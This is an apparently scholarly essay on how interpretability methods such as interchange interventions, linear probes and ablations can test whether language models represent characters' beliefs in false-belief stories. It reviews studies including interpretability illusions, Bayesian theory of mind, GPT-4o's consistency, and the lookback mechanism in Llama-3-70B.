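In the experiments closest to the problem of mindreading, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to use that algorithm. The input contained three yes-or-no facts, a, b and c. One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c", then answers yes if either holds. The other computes "a or c" and then checks b. The two always give the same answer, as theories of mindreading do on the standard stories, but their intermediate variables differ. With linear maps, the algorithm trained into a network's second layer scored essentially 100% at that layer, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored perfectly or nearly so.

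Linear maps could therefore tell two equivalent algorithms apart. But the wrong algorithm still scored about 65% to 75%, when a location the network doesn't use would have scored about 50%. A score of 75% for a belief variable could come from a network that runs a different algorithm.

Some networks encode information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite recurrent networks that do this on sequence tasks. A search restricted to linear maps could miss a belief encoded this way, but an unrestricted search would find a belief everywhere. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general solution.

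### A direction that ordinary runs do not use

Even a linear search can find a variable in the wrong place. Imagine a network that answers "box" when the score b + 3h₂ is positive and "basket" when it is negative. The number b is 1 when Sally thinks the marble is in the box and −1 when she thinks it is in the basket. A researcher is testing a place P that holds two numbers, h₁ and h₂, while b comes from somewhere else in the network. The first number, h₁, is a copy of b that no later layer uses. The second, h₂, would affect the answer if it changed, but it is 0 in every story, so nothing at P contributes to the answer in an ordinary run.

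We now swap along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. If Sally thinks "basket" in the original story and "box" in the counterfactual one, P is (−1, 0) in the first and (1, 0) in the second. The difference is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that component to the original P gives (0, 1). The score becomes −1 + 3 = 2 and the network answers "box", as the belief model predicts. The opposite swap also works, and when Sally's belief is the same in both stories, the swap changes nothing. The diagonal therefore has an IIA of 100% over all 64 pairs of stories. Swapping the whole of P instead gives (1, 0), which leaves the score at −1 and the answer at "basket".

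Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) identified this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. The direction combines a disconnected part (h₁), which varies with the input but has no effect, with a dormant part (h₂), which could have an effect but normally doesn't vary. They found such a direction in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on the indirect object task. It was in the hidden activations of the eighth feed-forward layer at the last token. Its disconnected part distinguished the two sentence patterns much better than the dormant part, which drove the effect. The illusion also occurred in 100-dimensional subspaces.

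*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) highlights two of their results. Swapping along the illusory direction reduced the difference between the two names' logits by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's entire hidden activation increased it by 8%. The paper also points out that the size of the edit would not reveal the problem, because the component of a difference between two activations along one direction is never longer than the whole difference.

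In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so a search for illusions may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Wu and colleagues nevertheless credit the examples with advancing the field, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the paper it answers.

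The objection to the definition seems fair. As *Whose Effect Is It?* notes, the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at its site, so a larger effect doesn't by itself show that a direction isn't genuine. But the example still matters for a claim about belief, whatever we call the direction. We want to know how the network answers ordinary false-belief stories, and we can't learn that from a direction that works only by activating a dormant pathway.

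### More than one algorithm for one network

Even if the search is sound and the swaps are genuine, more than one algorithm may fit the network. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could align with the same network, and a single algorithm could align with different subspaces of it. All of these explanations met the field's usual criteria.

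A second algorithm also solves the running example. A network could first compute where the marble really is, L xor M, and then reverse that answer if Sally missed a move. This gives the same result as L xor (M and S) in all eight stories. Both algorithms produce B in their last step, so a successful swap of B at a late layer supports them equally. Only swaps of the earlier variables can distinguish them.

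Something similar happens in language models of moderate size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that reproduce a behaviour. The circuits came from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and performed a copying task, with common words used for some and rare words for others. Connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, although the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions with words from the same group gave different circuits. Two researchers who find different "belief circuits" in a model may therefore have found two samples of one mechanism.

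### Checks on a successful search

Restricting the map to rotations or masks rules out the trick in Sutter and colleagues' proof, where a non-linear map computes the whole algorithm. The restriction doesn't guard against dormant pathways, and it helps only if the researcher chooses the kind of map before seeing the scores.

Testing on new stories catches maps that have memorised their training material, but new sentences are not enough if the names stay the same. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the test set used only new names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained language model. On the trained model, it was still perfect, and the linear map still scored reasonably high. A belief study should therefore hold out names, objects and containers as well as sentences. The diagonal direction in the invented network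 would still pass this check, because the dormant number responds to a swap in the same way whatever name Sally is given.

A random subspace with the same number of dimensions gives a baseline for the score. This baseline matters most for large subspaces, because replacing a large random part of a vector could change many answers. Sutter and colleagues, for example, swapped half of the dimensions at once in their language-model experiments. If the learned subspace beats the random ones, its particular directions matter and not just its size. But a random subspace has had no training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the score comes from the search itself. To test this, the researcher can repeat the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

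Ablation tests whether the network needs the subspace when it processes a story with no swap. The researcher deletes the subspace or replaces its values with their average. If the network uses the subspace for belief, its answers to false-belief questions should get worse. But deleting a direction can activate the dormant pathway, just as swapping it does. In the invented network, if Sally thinks "box", P is (1, 0), and deleting its diagonal part leaves (0.5, −0.5). The score becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network wrongly answers "basket". Deleting all of P leaves the score at 1, which correctly shows that the network doesn't need P. The whole vector is therefore worth ablating and swapping as well as the subspace, although ablating a real belief variable may have little effect if the network keeps a second copy elsewhere.

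Damage from ablation also needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the circuit hurt more than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. That looks like good evidence until one removes the circuits of the *other* tasks. With one of their two extraction methods, a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than the others did on average, and with the second method 5.4 points. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. For belief, the obvious comparison is a question about where the marble is. If ablation harms that answer equally, the subspace may serve story comprehension in general. (A simulation theorist would expect some shared damage, so this result would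 need careful interpretation.)

Testing a subspace on a new task helps rule out the possibility that it merely selects the next word. A researcher who finds a subspace using the question "Where will Sally look?" can test it, without further training, on a question about what Sally would say or on a story about the contents of a closed box. If the subspace represents Sally's belief, intervening on it should still work when the belief is of the same kind. General-purpose components may also transfer, so success is stronger evidence if the intervention doesn't change answers that don't depend on Sally's belief.

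Error bounds deal with the fact that IIA is an average over a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state which distribution of inputs and swaps the score is about, and then gives a confidence interval for it. If the number of swaps is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent swaps are enough to put the true average within ε of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to 738 swaps. For 2 points it is about 4,600.

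The formula isn't valid if a researcher watches the score as it comes in and stops when it is good. Asiaee offers intervals that hold at every sample size at once, but they are wider. After 738 swaps, the simplest version gives a margin of about 11 points instead of 5. In his experiments, a version that uses low variance in the scores to narrow the intervals reached a conclusion with 10 to 30 times fewer swaps. A researcher may also test more of the kinds of swap that seem to fail, as long as each of those swaps gets correspondingly less weight in the average.

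Stating the distribution is perhaps the more useful half of the proposal, because an IIA means little unless the reader knows what share of swaps should change the answer. The calculation assumes independent draws, so a thousand pairs made from twenty stories provide little evidence about a new story. A confidence interval also doesn't show whether the alignment is correct, since the diagonal direction in the invented network could have a certified score close to 100%.

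### Stating what the swaps support

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state which assumptions connect their scores to their conclusions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow the practice from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect is expected to state the conditions under which its data would reveal one. They list two assumptions for causal abstraction. The correspondence between network and algorithm must survive intervention, and the search must find real alignments rather than statistical artifacts. They want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

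None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, and eight relied at least partly on a score in place of an argument that the score identified the mechanism. They chose the ten deliberately, so the numbers don't estimate how common the problem is. A larger audit of 30 papers had similar results, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and they agreed on only 57% of their judgements about disclosure. Sutter and colleagues' results with untrained networks give a stronger reason to disclose assumptions than these counts do.

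*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates what an intervention supports from what people tend to conclude from it. If changing some activations makes a model refuse requests, that supports a claim about the effect of the change under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that changing them will have the same effect on other prompts. The evidence identifies a class of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart.

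Successful swaps of B support a similarly limited claim that, in stories like those tested, changing this subspace changes where the network predicts Sally will look. Saying that the network has a belief variable there is a stronger claim. It requires that the subspace hold B itself rather than the information used to compute it, that the network use the subspace in ordinary runs, and that rival algorithms fit worse. No experiment with a single high-level model can show that rival algorithms fit worse.

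## Theory-theory as a causal model with explicit belief variables

According to theory-theory, what Sally saw determines what she believes, and her belief and desire together determine what she does. The marble's real location affects the prediction only through what she saw. The eight stories about Sally test the step from seeing to believing, but they hardly test the step from belief to action, because Sally always wants the marble and so always goes where she thinks it is.

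To vary her desire, suppose that Sally is playing a game in which she must open one of the two containers. In some stories she wins by finding the marble (D = 1, seek), and in others she loses if she finds it (D = 0, avoid). This turns the eight stories into sixteen. The high-level model is then:

K = M and S

B = L xor K

A = B if D = 1, and 1 − B if D = 0

R = L xor M

K is 1 if Sally saw a move, B is where she thinks the marble is, A is the container she will open, and R is where the marble really is. The equations for K and B are the rules about perception. The equation for A is the law of action, which does not include R. R is the answer to "Where is the marble?", B to "Where does Sally think it is?", and A to "Which container will she open?"

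Every agent in the story has a separate set of these variables. If Ben is there too, his belief is L xor (M and S_Ben), where S_Ben is 1 if he was watching. The rule is the same as for Sally, but it applies to a different fact. (Anne is less useful as a second agent because she moves the marble herself, so her belief always matches reality.)

### What a swap of the belief should do

Swapping B should change the answers about Sally's belief and her action together, without changing the answer about reality or Ben's belief. How the action changes depends on D. If Sally comes to think the marble is in the box, she should open the box when she wants the marble and the basket when she wants to avoid it.

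This dependence on D fixes a weakness of the simpler test, which is that a location holding only the finished answer can pass it. Of the 256 ordered pairs of stories with D included, 64 differ in both B and D. In each of these pairs, Sally opens the same container in both stories, but the causal model predicts that she will open the other one after B is swapped.

In one of these pairs, the marble in the original story starts and stays in the basket, and Sally wants to avoid it. She thinks it is in the basket, so she opens the box. In the counterfactual story, the marble starts and stays in the box, and Sally wants to find it, so she also opens the box. The table shows how the answer to the original story after a swap depends on what the swapped place holds.

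| What the swapped place holds | Where Sally thinks it is | Which container she opens | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | basket | box | basket |
| Sally's belief (B) | box | basket | basket |
| The real location (R) | basket | box | box |
| Sally's desire (D) | basket | basket | basket |
| The starting place (L) | box | basket | box |
| The finished answer | box | box | box |

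Every row is different, so three questions about one pair of stories are enough to separate these six possibilities. (The row for R assumes that the network computes B from L and K. With the alternative algorithm, which starts from the real location, swapping R would give the same answers as swapping L.)

The reality question can also rule out the place in the network that holds only L, which scored 62.5% on the belief question in the pairs where the answer should change. L differs between the two stories in every one of those successes. If the network uses the same copy of L for both questions, each of these swaps also wrongly changes its answer about where the marble really is. Requiring both answers to be right would then lower the score on these pairs from 62.5% to zero.

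Replacing B and D together gives another check. In the example, replacing either one alone makes Sally open the basket instead of the box. Replacing both leaves her opening the box, because she now wants the marble and thinks it is there. If each replacement only made the word "basket" more likely, replacing both would make it more likely still.

In a transformer, a researcher can fairly easily ask all three questions about one swap. If the question comes after the story, the activations on the story's tokens are the same whichever question follows, because attention only reaches backwards. The researcher can therefore make the swap there, then try each question. A network might compute Sally's belief only after it receives the question, which theory-theory allows. The researcher then has to make the swap later, and the same subspace should work for both the belief question and the action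 question.

### A variable for minds only

Leslie's version of theory-theory makes a further demand, because he posits a mechanism specialised for mental states. Suppose that a camera replaces Sally and photographs the open containers either before or after Anne has had her chance to move the marble. Let S be 1 if the camera takes the picture after Anne's chance and 0 if it takes it before. Although a photograph is not a mental state, it can be out of date just as a belief can, and the marble's location in it is L xor (M and S), exactly the formula for Sally's belief.

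If the network has something like Leslie's mechanism, swapping the value of the variable for Sally's belief should not change its answer about what the photograph shows, and a value taken from a photograph story should not work as a belief. A theory-theorist who thinks children learn about minds with general-purpose abilities does not have to expect either result. The network could represent the content of beliefs, photographs and old maps with one variable and still use that variable in a theory of what Sally will do.

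Under Leslie's four-part format, a swap should also transfer between attitudes, because the format keeps the attitude separate from the description. The description from a story in which Sally pretends that the marble is in the box should also work in a story about what she believes. For Leslie, then, the variable has to transfer from pretending to believing but not from photographs to believing. It would not be very surprising if a language model failed this test, since it learns from text about everything and has no obvious reason to represent minds separately from other things. Such a failure would count against a specialised mechanism in that network, but not against the rest of theory-theory.

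### A theory or a list of answers

A large network could memorise the 48 answers to three questions about each of sixteen stories. Its answers would all fit the theory, but it would be odd to say that the network held the theory. The same problem came up for grammar. Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules they can't state, and W. V. Quine asked in 1970 how anyone could tell which rules speakers know, when many different sets of rules describe the same behaviour.

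Gareth Evans and Martin Davies explained tacit knowledge in terms of causes. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account to language models. On this account, tacit knowledge of a rule is more than behaving as the rule describes but less than having the rule written down inside the system. It mainly requires a single state or mechanism, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", to help cause all the judgements that follow from the rule. A network that has memorised its answers fails this condition because it has a separate process for each one.

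One principle is that someone who doesn't see an object being moved goes on believing it is where they last saw it. This principle yields judgements about where Sally thinks the marble is and which container she will open, and the same kinds of judgement about Ben and about any other object. If one internal state is responsible for all these judgements, changing it should change them all, whereas changing an entry in a memorised list should change only that entry. Budding likewise concludes that interventions can distinguish two systems that behave identically.

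This is very close to an interchange test. Swapping B and asking about both belief and action tests whether the two answers depend on one state. The interchange test is stricter in one respect. Davies's common factor need not represent anything an outsider could name, whereas the causal model specifies both that the shared state represents Sally's belief and what effect each of its values should have.

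In another respect, swapping B is a weaker test than theory-theory requires. A principle such as "people look for things where they believe them to be" corresponds to the mechanism that computes A from B and D, rather than to a value like B. Swapping B can show that the answers depend on one state without showing that one mechanism handles every case. To test for a shared mechanism, a researcher needs to intervene on the mechanism itself, for example by altering the components that combine belief with desire and checking that predictions about Sally, Ben and everyone else change together.

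Davies thought neural networks could not have tacit knowledge, because his account requires all inputs of the same kind to share some physical property that sends them through the same process. In a network, the pattern for a word depends on its context. For example, "coffee" may have different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that it is enough for language models to represent similar inputs with nearby vectors. She cites as evidence work by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The edit also changed the model's answers to paraphrases and related questions, which suggests those answers had a common source. She calls this evidence preliminary.

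Interchange interventions offer a more direct reply to Davies. They test whether one pattern can replace another, even if the two aren't identical. A researcher can take the pattern for the belief state in a story about Ben and an apple and insert it while the network processes a story about Sally and a marble. If the network's answers change as the causal model predicts, the two patterns play the same role in its reasoning about beliefs.

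The criterion separates a theory from a list, but not obviously from a simulation. If a mindreader uses their own decision-making system to predict everyone's behaviour, that system is also a common factor in all the predictions. By this standard, a simulator might count as tacitly knowing a theory of decision-making. The title of Davies and Stone's *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse* names this worry.

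### Bayesian theory of mind

Cognitive scientists have already written theory-theory as a causal model in much more detail. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, start from a diagram of the traditional account, in which the state of the world and the agent's position in it affect belief, and belief and desire cause action. They then give each step a probability. Belief becomes a degree of confidence in each possible state of the world. After an observation, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

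new belief in y ∝ P(observation | agent's position, y) × old belief in y

where y is one possible state of the world. The agent then tends to choose the action with the best expected balance of reward and effort. These two rules correspond to the equations for B and A in the running example, with room for uncertainty and for imperfect choices.

The main experiments use a hungry student looking for a food truck. There are Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks but only two parking spots. The student leaves his office, sees the Korean truck and walks past it. He finds the Lebanese truck behind a building, then turns round and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this say that he likes Mexican food best and that he probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

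An observer who reaches this conclusion has to reason from actions back to mental states. The later and fuller version of the model, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), does this by inverting the causal model:

P(mental states, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation)

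The first three factors on the right are the mechanisms for action, belief and perception. The last is what the observer thought likely beforehand.

In the marble game, what an observer can infer about Sally's belief from her action depends on what the observer assumes about her desire. Suppose the observer initially considers it equally likely that she thinks the marble is in the box or in the basket, and then sees her open the box. If the observer is 90% sure that she wants to find the marble, the probability that she thinks it is in the box rises to 90%. If she is equally likely to be seeking or avoiding it, that probability stays at 50%, but the observer can still infer that she either wants the marble and thinks it is in the box, or wants to avoid it and thinks it is in the basket.

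Both studies also tested versions of the model with a part removed. In one version from 2011, the agent always knows the true state of the world. In the running example, this means B = R, which gives the wrong answer in the two false-belief stories. In another, the agent never updates its initial belief, so B = L, which gives the wrong answer in the two stories where Sally watches the marble move. In the food-truck experiment, the full model matched people's judgements substantially better than either of these versions.

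In 2017, Baker and colleagues also tested a rival model that had no representation of the mind and inferred desires and beliefs directly from movement, on the principle that someone who walks towards a truck probably wants it. The full model again did better. This is good evidence that people's judgements have the structure of the theory, but it comes only from the answers people gave. The 2011 paper describes the model as an ideal observer, a standard for what someone with unlimited computing power would conclude. People could come close to that standard without going through the same steps as the model.

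### GPT-4o's predictions and inferences

If a language model uses one causal model both to predict actions and to infer mental states, its predictions and inferences should be consistent with each other. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They allowed its theory to differ from the human one. For example, a model could predict that people choose the fruit they dislike and still be consistent if it also inferred dislike from the choice.

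In their first setting, ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the contents of the containers, what the character believes is in them, and which fruits he likes (at least one). There are 9 possible contents, 9 possible beliefs and 3 possible desires, which makes 243 stories. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

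The 2025 draft of *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* compared GPT-4o's predictions with a set of rules for how people reason about beliefs, desires and effort. GPT-4o agreed with the rules in 87% of the stories. Always choosing the box would have produced 85% agreement, because the rules choose it in 85% of the stories, but GPT-4o chose it in only 74%. These percentages imply that GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of the 36 stories where the rules do, and in 29 where they don't. So it was quite sensitive to the stated beliefs and desires, but somewhat too likely to predict that the character would cross the room.

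The second setting, MovieWorld, has the same logical structure, with film genres in place of fruits. A character at a film festival can go to a screening that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. GPT-4o's agreement with the rules fell to 60%, and its predictions in the two settings correlated only moderately (r = 0.48). Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks an abstract model that applies in both settings.

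Judging by the percentages from the draft, at least part of the drop may have a narrower explanation. GPT-4o chose the later screening in all 36 stories where the rules predict that choice, and in 97 more where they predict the earlier one. All of its errors relative to the rules were in the same direction, as one would expect if it treated an 85-minute wait as a small drawback. Muchovej and colleagues also think the change from effort to time probably explains the lower agreement. A network could use the same law of action in both settings but differ from the rules in how unpleasant it takes waiting to be. People, too, often fail to apply a familiar rule to a new problem with the same structure, even when they have used the rule successfully before, so a failure to transfer doesn't show that there is no rule.

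To test consistency, the researchers gave GPT-4o an action and asked it to infer the character's beliefs, desires or both. They then put the inferred mental state into the original prediction task and checked whether GPT-4o would predict the action it had just explained. The table shows the draft's figures for how often it did so, along with the correlation between its inferences in the two settings.

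| What GPT-4o inferred | Action recovered, ContainerWorld | Action recovered, MovieWorld | Correlation between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 78% | 81% | 0.78 |
| Desires | 58% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Both | 56% | 89% | 0.39 |

There are only two actions, so inferences that ignored the action would still pass about half the time or more. The 56% and 58% in ContainerWorld are therefore very weak results, while those in MovieWorld are much better. A stricter check is whether GPT-4o's inferences match those that Bayes' rule gives from its own predictions. In ContainerWorld, the two were not positively correlated. For MovieWorld, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, report correlations of 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together.

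Muchovej and colleagues describe the predictions and inferences as unrelated, which seems too strong for the desires in MovieWorld but fair for most of the rest. Still, the results count against the idea that GPT-4o runs one causal model forwards to predict and backwards to explain. The results come only from GPT-4o, which the researchers queried in November 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

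Even for GPT-4o, the results don't show whether the network has a belief variable. A network might compute B and use it to predict actions, yet infer beliefs from actions by an unrelated shortcut. It would then fail the consistency test even though it predicted actions by the steps the theory describes. Conversely, a network that stored a long enough list of answers, or used behaviour rules that mimic B, could pass the test without representing a belief. ContainerWorld also gives the character's beliefs outright, so it can't test whether the network infers beliefs from what people have seen.

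An interchange intervention could use the same stories. Suppose that in the original story John likes only apples and thinks the box holds apples. In the counterfactual story he likes only oranges and thinks the box holds oranges. In both he thinks the basket holds some of each, so in both he should open the box. If a researcher swaps only the belief about the box, John should cross the room to the basket. The swap requires access to the network's activations, which OpenAI doesn't give for GPT-4o, so researchers have to use models whose weights they can run themselves, as in the lookback study.

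## What the lookback study found

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (preprint May 2025, fuller version at ICLR 2026), Nikhil Prakash, Natalie Shapira and colleagues proposed an algorithm for how language models answer questions about a character's beliefs, and tested its steps with interchange interventions in three models. In the algorithm, the model labels characters, containers and contents as it reads the story, then uses the labels to look up the answer when it reaches the question.

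### Stories about who filled what

Existing tests of mindreading are hard to edit in the way that swaps require. For example, one story in BigToM, an older dataset, has a flood and a gate that releases the water. If a researcher edits the story so that the gate stays closed, the rest of it stops making sense. Prakash and colleagues therefore built their own dataset, CausalToM, in which they can change each element without disturbing the others.

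In a typical CausalToM story, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The language model must say what Bob or Carla believes is in the bottle or the cup. Bob believes that the bottle holds beer, but he has no belief about the cup, so the right answer about the cup is "unknown". Three of the four story templates add sentences about who can see whom, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". With that sentence added, Bob also believes that the cup holds coffee. The stories draw on 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states (here, drinks).

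Before each story, the prompt states that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

Nobody in these stories ever refills a container, so a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. No character has a false belief like Sally's, which was true until Anne moved the marble.

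Of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tried, three got more than 80% of the questions right both with and without the sentences about visibility. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 stories.

| Model | No visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |

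The task was hard for many models of that generation. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored only 53% and 39%. Most of the detailed work used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each swap experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results describe how it reaches right answers and provide little evidence about its mistakes.

### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

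The algorithm begins by giving every character, object and state an ordering ID, a label that records whether it is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second. In 2024, Qin Dai and colleagues had found such labels in a small subspace of language models' activations and shown that editing that subspace changes which contents a model associates with which box.

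The algorithm uses these labels in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The network makes two copies of a label, which work like the halves of a cloakroom ticket, one kept with the coat and the other with its owner. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token next to the information to be retrieved, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head at the later token copies the payload there.

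The head computes its query from the pointer and its key from the address. If r_t is the residual stream at the later token and r_s the residual stream at an earlier one, then

attention from t to s ∝ exp((W_Q r_t) · (W_K r_s) / √d)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights and d is the length of the two vectors they produce. The pointer and address need not be identical vectors. They only have to give a large product after the head has transformed them.

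For a story without visibility sentences, the algorithm uses two lookbacks:

The binding lookback takes the ordering IDs of the character and the container in the question, finds the drink whose address has the same two IDs, and returns that drink's own ordering ID.

Answer lookback: take this ordering ID, find the drink that has it, and return the word.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The pointer is (second character, second object), which matches the address at "coffee". The binding lookback returns "second drink", and the answer lookback turns this into "coffee". A programmer would probably return the word at the first match, so the claim that the network retrieves "second drink" first is substantial.

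If the question is what *Bob* believes the cup contains, the pointer is (first character, second object), which matches neither address. The right answer is "unknown", but the published pseudocode has no step that produces it. The algorithm therefore covers only two of the four possible questions about such a story.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce lookbacks because a language model processes a story before it reaches any question about it, and there are many possible questions. Storing information under labels lets later tokens retrieve whatever turns out to be relevant, so the network doesn't have to prepare every answer in advance.

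### Coffee, tea and beer

The most telling experiment tests whether the network has a stage at which it holds "second drink" but not yet "coffee". In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer and then Carla fills the cup with coffee. In the counterfactual story, Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both stories end with the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, and the right answers are "coffee" and "tea" respectively.

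The researchers replace the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer", with the one from the counterfactual run. That token and the question before it are the same in both runs, so any effect must come from information about the story that the network has stored at that position. The predicted answer after the replacement depends on what that information is.

| What the vector at the colon holds | Answer after the swap |
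|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | coffee |
| The names to look up (Carla, cup) | coffee |
| The finished answer | tea |
| A pointer to the first drink | beer |

With a swap at any layer from 34 to 52, Llama-3-70B-Instruct consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Carla's drink came first in the counterfactual run, so the vector from that run directs the network to the first drink in the original story, which is Bob's. After layer 56, the same swap gave "tea" in all 80 pairs, because by then the vector contained the answer itself. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

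This experiment avoids some common problems with interchange interventions. Swapping a location that the network ignores would score zero, since "beer" is never the answer without a swap. The effect also appears when the researchers swap the whole vector, so it doesn't depend on a trained search that might have produced it. They got the same result when they used component masking to swap only a learned subspace.

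The result would also have been easy to miss. If the hypothesis had been that the colon holds the *content* of Carla's belief, the predicted answer would have been "tea" at every layer tested. Between layers 34 and 52 it would have scored close to zero, and a researcher might have concluded that the colon held nothing about her belief. The same thing could happen with Sally's marble. If the basket always comes first in the stories, a swap can't distinguish "basket" from "the first place mentioned". If the order varies, a causal model with the wrong kind of value will fail.

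What "first" refers to is less certain. The first character in CausalToM always handles the first object and the first drink, so a vector that recorded the position of the character, or just of the sentence, would also lead to "beer". Other experiments are needed to show that the network has switched from using the character's label to using the drink's.

### The steps before the pointer

For the binding lookback to work, each drink must carry the labels of the character and container that go with it. To test this, the researchers ran the model on a counterfactual story with the same characters, containers and drinks but with the two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the vector at "beer" with the one at "beer" from the other run, and did the same for "coffee". Because the words match, the swap should change nothing if the vectors hold only the identity of the drink. But if they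 also hold ordering IDs, "beer" now has the labels that "coffee" had. The question still points to (second character, second object), so the answer should change from "coffee" to "beer". This effect was strongest at layers 33 to 38. In the 2025 preprint, the subspace that produced it had 14 dimensions, compared with 8,192 for the full vector.

According to the algorithm, the labels should originate at the characters and containers themselves, and swapping the vectors there should change the answer only if the vectors at the two drinks are held fixed. Suppose the researchers make this swap, so that Carla and the cup are now labelled "first". If the rest of the network runs freely, the address at "coffee" and the pointer from the question both change to (first, first), so they still match and the answer stays "coffee". If the researchers instead hold the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the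 pointer changes, and it now matches "beer".

Both predictions held. Swapping the labels alone had little effect, and swapping them with the drinks held fixed produced "beer" for layers 20 to 34. This is good evidence for two copies of one label, because with only one copy, there would be no reason to expect the two changes to cancel.

The researchers also tested questions whose answer is "unknown" because the character and the container don't match. When they changed only the character's ordering ID so that the two matched, the model named the drink. The lookup therefore depends on both the character and the container. The table lists the steps in order for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

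| Layers | Where | What the swaps indicate is there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | characters and containers | their ordering IDs |
| 33 to 38 | drinks | the IDs of the character and container, and the drink's own ID |
| 34 to 52 | last token | the ordering ID of the right drink |
| after 56 | last token | the right drink |

The ranges overlap a little because each comes from a separate experiment, and information can remain at one position after the network has begun to copy it to another. Prakash and colleagues also compared the learned subspaces with the weights of individual attention heads. Heads in the later layers read most strongly from the subspace that holds the pointer, as expected if they carry out the answer lookback. This evidence is only correlational, but it agrees with the results of the swaps.

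### When one character can watch another

The algorithm so far handles only what characters did themselves. Mindreading also requires working out what they learned by watching, so Prakash and colleagues propose a third operation, the visibility lookback. They suggest that the network creates a visibility ID at a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. By matching the two, the network retrieves information about Carla that it can use to answer a question about Bob.

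In the original stories for this experiment, the character can't see what the other one does, and the answer is "unknown". In the counterfactual stories the character can, and the model should name the drink. The researchers tried the swap in three ways:

| Tokens swapped | Layers at which the model named the drink |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens only | after 31 |
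| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the swap works only if the researchers change both the visibility sentence and the question. Changing only the visibility sentence updates the address but leaves the old pointer at the question, and changing only the question does the reverse. In both cases the pointer and address don't match, so the network retrieves nothing.

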